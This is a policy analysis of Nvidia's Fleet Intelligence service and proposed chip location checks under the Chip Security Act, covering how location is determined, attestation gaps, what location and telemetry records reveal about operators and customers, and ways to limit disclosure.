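### Delay, address or declaration

Fleet Intelligence records each server's location as a compute zone, which the operator declares, and as a set of coordinates with a city and country. Nvidia does not explain in its public documentation where the coordinates come from, so it is unclear how Fleet Intelligence determines where a GPU is.

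A compute zone is a label for servers in similar locations, such as a data centre, a state or a country. In the first versions of the service, an administrator assigned servers to zones by hand on the dashboard. The agent now supplies the label, but the operator still chooses it by typing it into the command that enrols the server. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the label is optional and the operator can overwrite or clear it at any time. The agent stores the label on the server and keeps it when the server is enrolled again, unless the operator enters a new one. A server moved from Johor to Kuala Lumpur could go on reporting its old zone, because the label records what the operator entered rather than a measured location.

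The coordinates could come from measuring delay, as The Standard reported. That report relied on unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters in December 2025. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* summarised the same account, so the two are not independent evidence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) later reported that the service combines delay with other server data, but gave no source for this.

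Nvidia's own material is at least as consistent with an address lookup. The service records each server's public internet address, and commercial address databases typically return a country, region, city, latitude and longitude, the same five entries as Nvidia's location field. In the April 2026 version of the agent, Nvidia's *machineinfo* (2026) code includes a function that uses the public address to get information about the server's provider. The code's list of machine details has no entry for coordinates or delay. Nvidia's servers therefore probably add the coordinates after the data arrives, but they could calculate them from an address, a delay or both.

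A relay can make an address lookup return the wrong location, but it cannot make a distant chip reply sooner. Even an honest operator may send the agent's traffic through a relay such as a proxy, and Nvidia's troubleshooting advice for servers behind a firewall includes checking their proxy settings. If the operator ran its relay in Singapore and its GPUs in Johor, an address lookup could put the GPUs in the wrong country.

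The record also contains no round-trip times, landmarks or margin of error. A latitude with four decimal places looks accurate to about 10 metres, but the true error could be hundreds of kilometres. Nvidia's sample record illustrates how such numbers can mislead. It gives the city as Baltimore, but its coordinates are about 27 kilometres south of the city centre, and its region code is one Amazon uses for its data centres in northern Virginia. The sample is invented, so it isn't evidence of the real error. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts location accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, which is too coarse to tell Singapore from Malaysia.

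It is also unclear whether Nvidia connects the location to the attestation. The agent requests a nonce, has the GPU sign it and sends the evidence to Nvidia. The attestation code (Nvidia, 2026) records the result, any error and when the agent last refreshed the nonce, but not how long the GPU took to reply. Nvidia may time the exchange on its own servers without documenting it. If Nvidia does not time the exchange, an operator could run the agent in Johor and forward its attestation requests to a chip in Shenzhen.

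Nvidia could resolve most of this by publishing its method and its error rates by country. Until it does, a regulator should treat the coordinates like an ordinary address lookup, which can help find mistakes and careless smugglers but does not prove that a chip is at its recorded location.

### The gap for Hopper chips

Fleet Intelligence can attest only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It monitors the earlier Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but does not verify their identity with a signature. Since version 1.3.0, its agent has also supported the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace families, again without attestation.

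This limit comes from Fleet Intelligence, not the chips. Nvidia's general attestation software collects evidence from GPUs "starting in the Hopper generation", according to its *GPU Evidence* reference, and the example in the manual for its command-line tool comes from a Hopper chip. So Nvidia could probably extend Fleet Intelligence to Hopper with a software update, though it has not announced one.

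Until then, an operator could move an H100 to China, replace it with a different GPU, and alter the agent to report the missing chip's serial number. The daily attestation would not reveal the substitution, because the service does not attest Hopper chips. An inspector could still find it by comparing the serial numbers in the building with those in the inventory report. This gap in attestation will matter less as operators replace their H100s, but smugglers have already moved large numbers of Hopper chips, and an H100 remains useful for years.

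On newer chips, Nvidia's installation notes also limit the service's attestation to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode, a setting that encrypts a customer's data while the GPU processes it and hides it from the operator. A cloud company that offers this protection may be unable to use the service to attest the same chips, so a regulator should not treat a missing attestation from such a system as a sign of smuggling.

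### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia first presented the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data centre operators save power, find overheating machines and spot failing parts. The announcement did not mention smuggling, but it said that Nvidia's GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors, which was a sensitive subject for customers outside the United States. A program that an operator chooses to install is compatible with that statement, even if it reports the location of every GPU.

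Reuters had meanwhile learned of the location feature from its sources. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that Nvidia officially marketed the feature to large cloud companies for managing their fleets. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the feature could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

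Nvidia later released the service at no charge to all owners, operators and tenants of its data-centre GPUs. It had developed the service with feedback from two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN. By then, monitoring had apparently become less voluntary in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

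On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, are cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Martin quotes Nvidia as saying the requirement is "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia also said it would apply the new US rules on remote access worldwide and continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress.

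*Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the records feed into BIS audits. Software that began as a maintenance aid therefore has a role in export enforcement, although no law yet requires operators to use it. Nvidia has not published what BIS receives, how often, or whether the records come from Nvidia or its customers. The inventory report would be the natural choice for these audits because it contains serial numbers and locations but no workload data.

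The service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs when Nvidia announced the requirement. That is a large trial, but Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000 chips. Nvidia has not published how many of the GPUs are outside the United States, how many are Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips that it can attest, or how many belong to companies that would have joined anyway. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

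The requirement sensibly targets companies that rent out GPUs in Southeast Asia, where much of the suspected diversion takes place. But it does not cover manufacturers or universities that buy chips for their own use, or front companies that never switch their chips on. It may also be awkward for neoclouds that rent out entire servers, because the customer then controls the operating system and could stop the agent, and a single command disconnects a server from the service.

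### The dispute over feasibility

Nvidia had demonstrated location software privately and announced it as a product before the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which it is a member, called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed computer chips, had argued from the beginning that the technology existed. He told Reuters in an earlier interview that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts whom Reuters consulted agreed. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that this answer goes further than anything Nvidia had stated publicly.

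Foster supports the bill, so his account would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits Nvidia's decision to require foreign neoclouds to use its tool. The association also had an interest in the outcome because it represents the companies that would have to comply. Its claim that the mandates may be infeasible is especially weak because the bill would also accept inspections and company certifications, which need no new technology.

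The association's other complaint, that the technology is "untested", has more merit. Neither the published trials nor Nvidia's rollout shows how often a worldwide system would wrongly fail an honest operator, or whether a smuggler who fully controls the servers could deceive it. To answer those questions, Nvidia would have to let outside researchers test Fleet Intelligence on chips in known places, including some set up to appear elsewhere.

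## What location records reveal about operators and customers

Even when every chip passes a location check, each chip's reply adds its identity, a network address and the time to a log. After a few months, that log can show how many chips a company runs, when it added more and which sites lost power. Learning much about the company's customers usually requires other records as well.

A hypothetical operator has 8,192 H100s: 6,144 at site A in Johor Bahru, 1,024 at site B in Kuala Lumpur and 1,024 at site C in Osaka. Each chip answers a landmark once a week. The table shows what an observer could learn from different records and how good the evidence is. "Documented" means that a source describes the record as containing this information. "Demonstrated elsewhere" means that researchers have drawn the same inference from similar data. "Reasoned" means that the inference follows from how the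 check works but has no published test.

| What the observer has | What it shows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Signed replies, each marked "not in China" | 8,192 chips running, none in China | Reasoned |
| Country-level results | 7,168 chips in Malaysia and 1,024 in Japan | Reasoned |
| Site-level results | 6,144 chips at A and 1,024 each at B and C | Reasoned |
| The landmark's own log | A network address and a delay for each reply | Documented |
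| The same log, sorted by address or delay | Which Malaysian chips are at A and which at B | Reasoned |
| A chip registry | The buyer's name and the declared site or country | Documented |
| Telemetry | How busy each chip is | Documented |
| Telemetry and a trained classifier | Whether a chip is training a model | Demonstrated elsewhere |

### Fleet size and computing power

The coarsest result in the table gives the same total number of chips as the finest, because the total comes from the identifiers, not the locations. If 8,192 different keys sign replies in a week, at least 8,192 chips are running. Retries and extra landmarks do not change the count, since each chip always signs with the same key. IAPS compares attestation to the registers that phone networks use to block stolen handsets, which work because every handset has a permanent number. A chip's key likewise lets anyone who holds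 the records recognise the chip wherever it turns up.

The observer also has to know that all 8,192 chips belong to one company. Nvidia could look this up in its sales records and BIS in its licence files. A firm that only ran landmarks would have to guess from the network addresses.

A rival could estimate the total without any official records. A customer that rents a whole server can normally read the identifiers of its GPUs. Suppose the rival rents 500 chips, notes their identifiers, and later rents another 500, of which 30 turn out to be the same. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way:

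*fleet size ≈ 500 × 500 ÷ 30 ≈ 8,300*

The estimate would be too low if the operator tended to give the rival the same machines. The estimate requires no location check, so operators that rent out whole servers already face this exposure.

Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each gives the fleet's peak computing power. The certificate that comes with a signature identifies the chip's model, and an H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the fleet's peak is about 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Even if every chip ran at full speed on one job, the operator would need 141 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order. At a more realistic 40 per cent utilisation, it would need almost a year. IAPS suggests that finding a cluster could give a rough estimate of the size of the model someone is training there.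 But the chip count gives only an upper limit, because the chips may be running many small jobs or sitting idle.

The 1,024 chips at site B have about 16 million units of total processing performance, above the November rule's limit of 12 million. An official could therefore tell that renting all of B to Chinese companies would matter under the rule, but not whether the operator had done so.

### Growth, moves and outages

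Suppose that 512 new identifiers appear in Malaysia in the tenth week, too many to be routine replacements. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, the operator in the example would replace 37 chips a year across all three sites. The observer can be fairly confident that the operator has expanded in Malaysia by about 7 per cent, perhaps before it has told its investors.

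If the operator then moves 256 chips from A to B, the country-level results do not change. If it moves them from A to C, the same 256 identifiers disappear from Malaysia and reappear in Japan. Without identifiers, the observer could not tell this move from a closure in Malaysia and an unrelated purchase in Japan.

Outages are harder to spot with a weekly check. If all the chips at B answered in the same minute each week, a six-hour power cut would have only a 1 in 28 chance of overlapping the check. If the landmark spread its checks evenly over the week, about 37 of B's chips would miss their check, unless the landmark tried them again later.

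A longer outage reveals more. If site B is offline for a week, 1,024 identifiers disappear from the results together and later return together, which suggests that those chips share a building. The observer can then follow site B as a group, even though every result still gives the location only as Malaysia. Chips that first appear in the same week probably belong together too. These inferences can be wrong, because a customer's maintenance schedule or a firewall change could also make a group of chips disappear from the results.

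### The landmark's log

A regulator might receive only a country for each chip, but the landmark also receives a network address, which it needs to exchange messages with the server. Anyone with the landmark's log could look up the address in a commercial database. If A and B use different internet connections, these lookups would divide the 7,168 Malaysian chips into groups of 6,144 and 1,024.

A smuggler can defeat such a lookup with a relay, but an honest operator has less reason to disguise its address. The lookup can therefore expose compliant companies' sites and still miss smuggled chips.

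Sending all three sites' traffic through one gateway would hide their separate addresses, but the delays might still reveal the sites. B needs at least 3 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre, while A, just across the strait, might need only one. IAPS also points out that a sudden change in a chip's usual delay may mean someone has moved it, although a network change can have the same effect. If a landmark keeps its raw timings, they could reveal that the 256 chips moved from A to B, even if the landmark reported only "Malaysia" to the regulator before and after the move.

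### What a registry adds

Someone with a registry of declared sites can read the operator's declaration that 1,024 chips share a building in Kuala Lumpur, without having to infer it. The location check adds evidence that the chips are still running and that the declaration is not obviously false.

BIS already has some of this information. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, licence applications and export filings list quantities and end users, but they record past shipments, not what is on site today. Data centres in the validated end-user programme also report to BIS twice a year. A registry with weekly checks would give BIS a nearly current inventory, including for operators outside the programme.

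The US government already keeps the details of individual export shipments from the public for commercial and national-security reasons, according to Avellar and Grunewald. A registry would deserve at least as much protection, since it would show where the chips went after that shipment.

### What telemetry shows about the work

So far, the observer knows how many chips the operator has and roughly where they are, but not what the chips are doing. Studies published in 2026 show that telemetry, such as power and utilisation readings, can reveal whether a GPU is training a model.

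Training looks different from inference because it involves more steps. In inference, a finished model answers a question using only a forward pass, in which data flows through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to correct the model, and an update that applies the corrections. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of data takes about three times as much energy as inference.

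Other programs have their own patterns of power use. *Minos* (2026), a study of GPU power use on shared computing clusters, compares two programs on an AMD MI300X chip. A language model answering questions produced power spikes throughout its run, while a scientific program stayed near idle most of the time, with occasional large bursts.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labels each short stretch of GPU readings as training or not training. The readings are taken once a second from nine counters that Nvidia's GPUs report without slowing down. Fleet Intelligence collects most of the same quantities.

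In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a GPU's power cable and measured the current ten million times a second. They used these measurements to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also used a probe, but recorded the current during the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different from that recording.

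| Study | Data | Result on ordinary or declared work | Result when the operator hides training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detection for the hardest new disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen | 48–88% for the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an extra rule |
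| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes found, with a median delay of 3 seconds |

Rahman and Tajdari's result is the most relevant to Fleet Intelligence, because it needs no extra equipment and worked on GPU models that the classifier had not been trained on. However, the classifier misclassified about 3 per cent of other work as training. If all 8,192 chips in the example were doing inference and an observer judged each from a single 30-second recording, about 250 would appear to be training. Repeated recordings should reduce these errors. Comparing chips should also help, since a large training run keeps thousands of them busy in sync. Accuracy might fall if Nvidia stored readings less often than once a second.

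The two probe studies show how much information a power cable carries, but they are weaker evidence about a whole data centre because each used a single H200. When Kimpson recorded 300 new traces following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, the classifier scored 0.933 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, slightly below their 0.955. Kimpson's own method also depends on the operator running only the declared work while the verifier records it. An operator who secretly ran training during that recording could make the detector miss training later. No location check requires a probe, although a landlord with access to the power supply could install one without touching the tenant's software.

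Evasion seriously weakens enforcement but does much less to reduce the privacy risk. An operator could forge the readings or disguise the work itself, but disguising it reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. Companies with nothing to hide from a regulator will not accept that slowdown, so the accuracy on ordinary work is the better guide to what they would disclose.

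Researchers have also tried to identify which model or type of work a GPU is running. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) provides more than 17,000 GPU recordings for this purpose, labelled by which of ten neural networks was running. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system that distinguished families of inference work with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but it needed detailed counters that made programs take at least 13 times as long to run. Gargiulo and Kulp list attacks that recovered a model's design, its weights or a user's text, but those attacks relied on richer signals, such as magnetic emissions or the path of each request through the model. These results do not show that once-a-second power readings can expose a customer's prompts or data.

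A training schedule can still be valuable. If telemetry shows all 6,144 chips at A training for six weeks at 40 per cent utilisation, an observer can calculate that the run used about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Before the developer announced anything, a competitor would learn the approximate scale of a new model and when the run ended.

### When a customer is exposed

These inferences are only about the operator unless a chip can be linked to a customer, and location alone rarely provides that link in a large shared cloud. Suppose that 200 customers share site A and the operator reassigns chips every hour. A weekly reading that places a chip in Johor Bahru reveals nothing about any of these customers, including which country they are in.

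The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, repeats the objection that a chip's location does not show who is using it. That point equally supports the conclusion that location data reveals little about customers in a shared cloud.

A customer that fills a whole site is more exposed. If one AI developer rents all of B and a press release mentions it, everything the records show about B also applies to that developer, including its computing capacity, growth and outages. A tenant that filled site C would be even more exposed, because C is the operator's only site in Japan. Anyone who knows this can identify the building from a country-level result as well as from a street address. Coarse location therefore protects customers least in countries where an operator has few sites. This conclusion is reasoned from the example, but the example is realistic, since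 AI developers do rent entire data centres.

Monitoring software on a rented machine can reveal who the customer is. If a customer enrols its rented servers in Fleet Intelligence under its own account, Nvidia can connect the customer's name to particular chips, their location and their activity. If the operator enrols them, Nvidia sees only the operator's account, unless a hostname or tag includes the customer's name. Nvidia says the tool lets "customers" verify the identity and location of their products. Under Nvidia's new requirement for foreign cloud companies, those customers are the operators, and the people renting from them may never have agreed to the software.

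Billing and allocation records link chips to customers. An operator's log might show that a customer had 2,000 chips from 3 March to 24 March. The location check contributes only the chip identifiers, but someone who also had the telemetry could match it to the log by chip and date, and find that the customer had spent those three weeks training a model.

The operator learns almost nothing new about its customers from a location check, because it already knows who they are, which machines they rent and how much power those machines draw.

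### What each outsider could obtain

Nvidia, governments and hackers would start from different records, so the same check would tell them different things.

| Who | What they probably have already | What a check with chip identifiers adds | What would expose customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Sales records and, for enrolled servers, telemetry | Regular evidence that each chip is running, plus addresses and delays if it runs the landmarks | Tenants' own accounts, or names in hostnames and tags |
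| The US government | Licence applications and shipment filings | A current country for each chip, or a site if it keeps a register | Customer records that it demands from the operator |
| The host government | Permits, customs records and company filings for sites on its territory | Little, unless it obtains logs from the operator or a local landmark | Customer records that it demands under local law |
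| An intruder | Public information | Whatever the hacked system has stored | Stolen billing or account data |

Nvidia would have the fullest picture if it ran both the landmarks and Fleet Intelligence. It sells chips to competing companies, and knowing early which of them are expanding or leaving chips idle would be commercially useful. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest.

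How much the US government would see is disputed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that companies would keep the location data and notify officials only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering, with no live feed to any agency. This is a fair description of the reporting duty in the early bills, but it omits the register that the Commerce Department could keep.

Officials can also ask for what a company has stored. Senator Scott opened the December hearing by announcing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all records relating to the committee's inquiry, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang described Nvidia as "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government about smuggling. Leaving location data with companies limits officials' routine access to it, but foreign operators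 can't be sure that the US government won't obtain it.

As the host government, Malaysia could learn a good deal about A and B from permits and inspections, but a landmark on its territory would not necessarily hold any information about C. The government might be more interested in the American records than in the chips. If BIS or Nvidia had a weekly inventory of every large AI data centre in Malaysia, it would know more about the country's computing capacity than Malaysian officials did.

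A central database would be the most valuable target for intruders. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that hackers who exploited a flaw in the checking mechanism might obtain the locations of chips in government, military and critical infrastructure systems. Tech Policy Press published a similar warning that tracking could "broadcast sensitive locations". In a delay check, however, the chip has no information about its location, so a hacker who broke into its checking software would not find coordinates there. The landmark logs and the registry are a greater risk because one theft could expose many operators.

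The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a software check would use attestation features already in the chips and introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. This reply doesn't address the worry about the database of location records. Operators of secret sites could replace network checks with audits that the Chip Security Act would accept, but someone would then have to protect the auditors' reports.

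### The dispute over privacy and trust

Supporters argue that a delay check discloses only an approximate location. The Heritage Foundation claims that the check can confirm where a chip is "without sending any additional data", but it also reveals the chip's identity and network address. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that nobody could use the check to see a customer's models, data or computations. This is correct, because a timed signature contains no information about them.

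The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that Nvidia already collects far more invasive data than a location check would, including power patterns that could reveal training schedules. The workload studies support this. But an operator might willingly share such data with its supplier to keep its machines running well and still object to a government check. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence for some foreign companies, with BIS audits in mind, makes it harder to separate sharing data with a supplier from undergoing a government check.

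Chipmakers have focused on cost and sales. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to object to the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements, according to Transformer. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility first. Transformer also reports that Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same problem, because either could make foreign customers lose trust in the company. CSIS, a Washington think tank, likewise asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether such measures would preserve global trust in US technology.

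The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that exports would suffer more if the United States could not check where chips go, because it would then restrict sales to whole regions and give customers there more reason to buy Chinese chips. One seller's reaction gives this some support. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at the American server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the November licensing rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and were delaying honest Malaysian customers. But he said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help those customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it".

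Rudometkin is one salesman at one American company, so his answer does not settle whether foreign governments would accept the same bargain. It suggests that operators who need a licence may mind the disclosure less than the delay. Operators in countries where no licence is needed would get less in return for disclosure.

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US limits. The regulator mentioned location tracking and remote shutdown. Transformer reports that the proposed tracking law appeared to have added to the authorities' concerns.

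Nvidia responded that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that both would be bad ideas. It also said that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes with approval. The distinction between user-controlled software and a backdoor is weaker when Nvidia requires the program, even if the operator still runs it.

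The Chinese authorities had an interest in discouraging a measure against smuggling chips into China, so their complaint is poor evidence of a flaw in the H20. The worry about information is easier to defend. If Nvidia or BIS regularly received signed replies from chips that Chinese companies had bought lawfully, Americans could count those chips and see when the companies added more, and any government might object to a rival knowing this.

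In August 2025, Reason relayed news of hidden trackers in some server shipments, which gave foreign buyers another reason for suspicion. The news showed that the US government was willing to track American hardware without telling the buyer. This did not contradict Nvidia's statement about its chips, but a chipmaker's promise cannot rule out tracking by the government.

### Remote shutdown is a separate objection

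Many of the most alarming objections to the Chip Security Act concern kill switches, not location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that hackers could use a shutdown mechanism to disable chips in hospitals or critical infrastructure and put lives at risk. This is a strong argument against kill switches, but a delay check would not let an attacker shut chips down because, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out, a chip that failed the check would keep running as before.

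The two sides also disagree about the relevance of the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access mechanism the next year, and the government abandoned the project. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law treats Clipper as a warning against deliberate weaknesses in hardware. Supporters reply that Clipper let officials read private messages, whereas a location check would not access a customer's data. The comparison is therefore weak for delay checks but much stronger for remote shutdown, which, like Clipper, would require someone other than the chip's owner to hold a powerful secret.

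Critics still have some reason to worry that location checks could lead to locks on chips, since the bill does not forbid kill switches. IAPS, which supports location checks, lists "region locking" among the actions a regulator could take if it could not verify a chip's location. This would disable the chip, or slow its connections to other chips until the owner explained the failed verification. IAPS compares region locking to printer cartridges that work only in the region where the manufacturer sold them.

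A foreign buyer would have to trust whoever controls the chip's firmware, since the same kind of update that adds a location check might also add a lock. Nvidia already writes and signs the firmware for its chips, so it has that control whether or not Congress requires a location check.

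## Limiting what a check discloses

Much of what the hypothetical operator's location records revealed came from details that a check against smuggling does not need. To rule out China, a regulator must know that a chip replied quickly enough, but does not need the network address, the name of the nearest landmark or the minute of the reply. Leaving these out protects the operator, but usually also removes information that investigators could use.

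### What the answer contains

A landmark can report its measurement as coordinates, a distance bound, or only a pass or fail. Suppose a chip at site A in Johor Bahru answers a landmark in central Singapore within 1 millisecond.

| Form of the answer | What BIS learns | What BIS would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | An estimated position, perhaps the building | A sale or rental that leaves the chip in place |
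| Distance bound | The chip is within 150 km of central Singapore | Also moves inside that circle, such as Johor to Singapore |
| Pass or fail | The chip is outside China | Also every move between permitted places |

Even a pass reveals a chip's rough location if the report names the landmark. A chip can pass at the Osaka landmark only if it is within about 960 kilometres, which in practice means it is in Japan or South Korea. The report should therefore leave out the landmark's name.

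Reporting only whether a chip passed makes later investigations harder. If the Commerce Department adds a country to the forbidden list, it can recheck old distance bounds to see which chips might have been there, but an old pass shows only that the chip complied with the list at the time. BIS also can't check a landmark's arithmetic from a pass, so it would have to test the landmarks, for instance with chips in known places.

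The operator can also limit what a check reveals to the landmark. A landmark in Singapore can rule out China if the reply arrives within 13 milliseconds, because even light in a vacuum could not travel to China and back in that time. The operator's servers could delay fast replies so that every chip at sites A and B appears to respond in 10 milliseconds. The delays would then show only that each chip was within 1,500 kilometres, and would no longer distinguish the two sites. Sending the traffic through a relay in Singapore would also hide the sites' network addresses.

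Neither trick helps a smuggler, because neither makes a distant chip reply sooner. A regulator could safely allow both, but should say so in the specification, since software that looks for odd delays would otherwise flag honest operators. The 2.4-millisecond limit in Seoul leaves hardly any room for such delays.

### How often, and how many chips

Frequent checks give BIS earlier warning, but they also record outages and expansions more precisely. The record can be made less precise by letting each chip pass its check at any time within a set period and recording only the period, so that a six-hour power cut doesn't show up.

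The drawback is that the gap between two passes can be almost twice as long as the period. With calendar months, a chip could pass on 1 January and leave for Shenzhen the next day, and nobody would notice until the end of February. Two-week periods keep the longest gap just under four weeks. They also leave time to retry after an attack that floods the landmarks with traffic, since IAPS expects most such attacks to last only hours. The landmark could instead call at random moments, which would make cheating harder to plan, but every missed call would reveal an outage.

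Checking a random sample discloses less than checking every chip, and is still likely to catch a large diversion. If the operator ships 256 of its 8,192 chips to China, a random sample of 100 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the operator ships a single server of eight chips, the chance is only 9 per cent, though drawing a new sample each week would raise it to about 92 per cent over half a year.

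But drawing a random sample requires a list of all the chips, so whoever keeps the list knows the size of the fleet anyway. Sampling hides the fleet's growth from the landmark but hides little from the list keeper. It isn't needed to save money either. Feldgoise told Tavenner that in more than 10 million scenarios CSET had simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did.

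Sampling makes more sense for checks that require handling the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Meeting such a short deadline is evidence that the chip was already in the country. BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock in the meantime.

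Unlike delay checks, random returns work on chips that are switched off. They also disclose little about where a chip was, because a courier can collect it from any site in the country. Owners may still dislike handing their hardware to American officials, and Avellar and Grunewald call the method "relatively invasive". They would start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The diplomatic posts there would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

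### What to keep and what to report

A landmark needs the raw delay and the network address only until it has worked out whether the chip passes. If the chip passes, the landmark could delete both immediately. IAPS would flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days, so someone has to keep the readings from failed checks at least that long. Landmarks calibrate by timing one another, so calibration doesn't require keeping more.

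Early deletion prevents investigators from re-examining the passes from March if they discover in June that an operator had rented an unusually fast private line, or that someone had tampered with a landmark. A regulator worried about this could keep encrypted logs for, say, 30 days and give the key to a separate body. That is still far shorter than the 365 days Nvidia keeps Fleet Intelligence data by default.

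Operators would also want evidence that the landmark deletes what it should. IAPS suggests running landmarks inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program they are running. An operator could then confirm that the landmark is running a published program that includes the deletion step. The data centre that hosts the landmark could still log the addresses crossing its network, so the relay remains useful.

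The next choice is whether BIS should receive reports on chips that pass. If it receives only reports of exceptions, it learns nothing about an operator in good standing, not even how many chips that operator has. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* similarly describes the bill as having companies, rather than the government, prove where their chips are, but the bill does not limit officials to reports of exceptions.

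If operators report only exceptions, BIS cannot tell an operator that has stopped checking its chips from one whose chips all pass. A short statement each period that the checks took place, and how many failed, if any, would solve this. Reporting only exceptions would also hide small patterns from BIS, such as five operators each losing one server bought from the same reseller. Finding these requires someone who sees all the results.

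O'Gara and colleagues describe a more radical option, in which the chip enforces the rule itself and reports nothing. This would be the most private design, but it requires a chip that can restrict its own operation, the feature many foreign buyers fear most.

### Who runs the check

Someone still has to run the landmarks and receive the results. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers set up the landmark network. Nvidia could probably start soonest, because it already controls the firmware and issues the certificates. But it would be checking its own customers. It could lose a buyer and face awkward questions about the original sale each time it found a diversion, and it would learn which customers were expanding. When Nvidia said it had accounted for "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, outsiders had no way to check.

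BIS has no sales to protect and already holds the licence records, but its capacity is limited. Avellar and Grunewald point to its small budget and outdated technology, and doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for the 2027 fiscal year would be enough. Foreign operators may also object. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai warns that American regulators could obtain the location and operating status of servers at research institutions in Europe or Asia. A Chinese university is not a neutral party here, but the Chip Security Act's optional register would allow much of this.

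To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run both the landmarks and the reporting servers, which collect the results. That seems the best of the three choices, provided that operators do not choose and pay the third party themselves, which would bring the conflict back. It would take some preparation, since Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has no accreditation scheme even for export auditors. A third party in the United States would also have to obey American courts, so it would give foreign operators some distance from BIS but not immunity.

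CSET also recommends making a single entity responsible for reporting misplaced chips. This is meant to reduce non-compliance, since successive owners could otherwise blame one another for a missing report. The risk is that one database would then cover everyone, and O'Gara and colleagues expect such a database to attract attackers even if the agency itself behaves well.

An exclusion check eases this conflict because a chip may be anywhere outside the forbidden countries. The responsible body needs to know who has the chip, but not its street address. O'Gara and colleagues sensibly add that any custodian should share information with as few people as possible, define who may see what and when, and disclose nothing without the owner's knowledge.

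CSET proposes letting each responsible entity choose its own method at first, then having BIS decide after a testing period whether to prescribe one. BIS could use that period to compare how much each method discloses as well as how many chips it finds.

It also helps to divide the records, so that the chipmaker knows who bought which chip, the third party sees the replies, and BIS is told of exceptions. This protects operators only as long as the three do not combine their records. Cryptography can make the protection depend less on their choosing not to.

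### Proving that a chip is genuine without naming it

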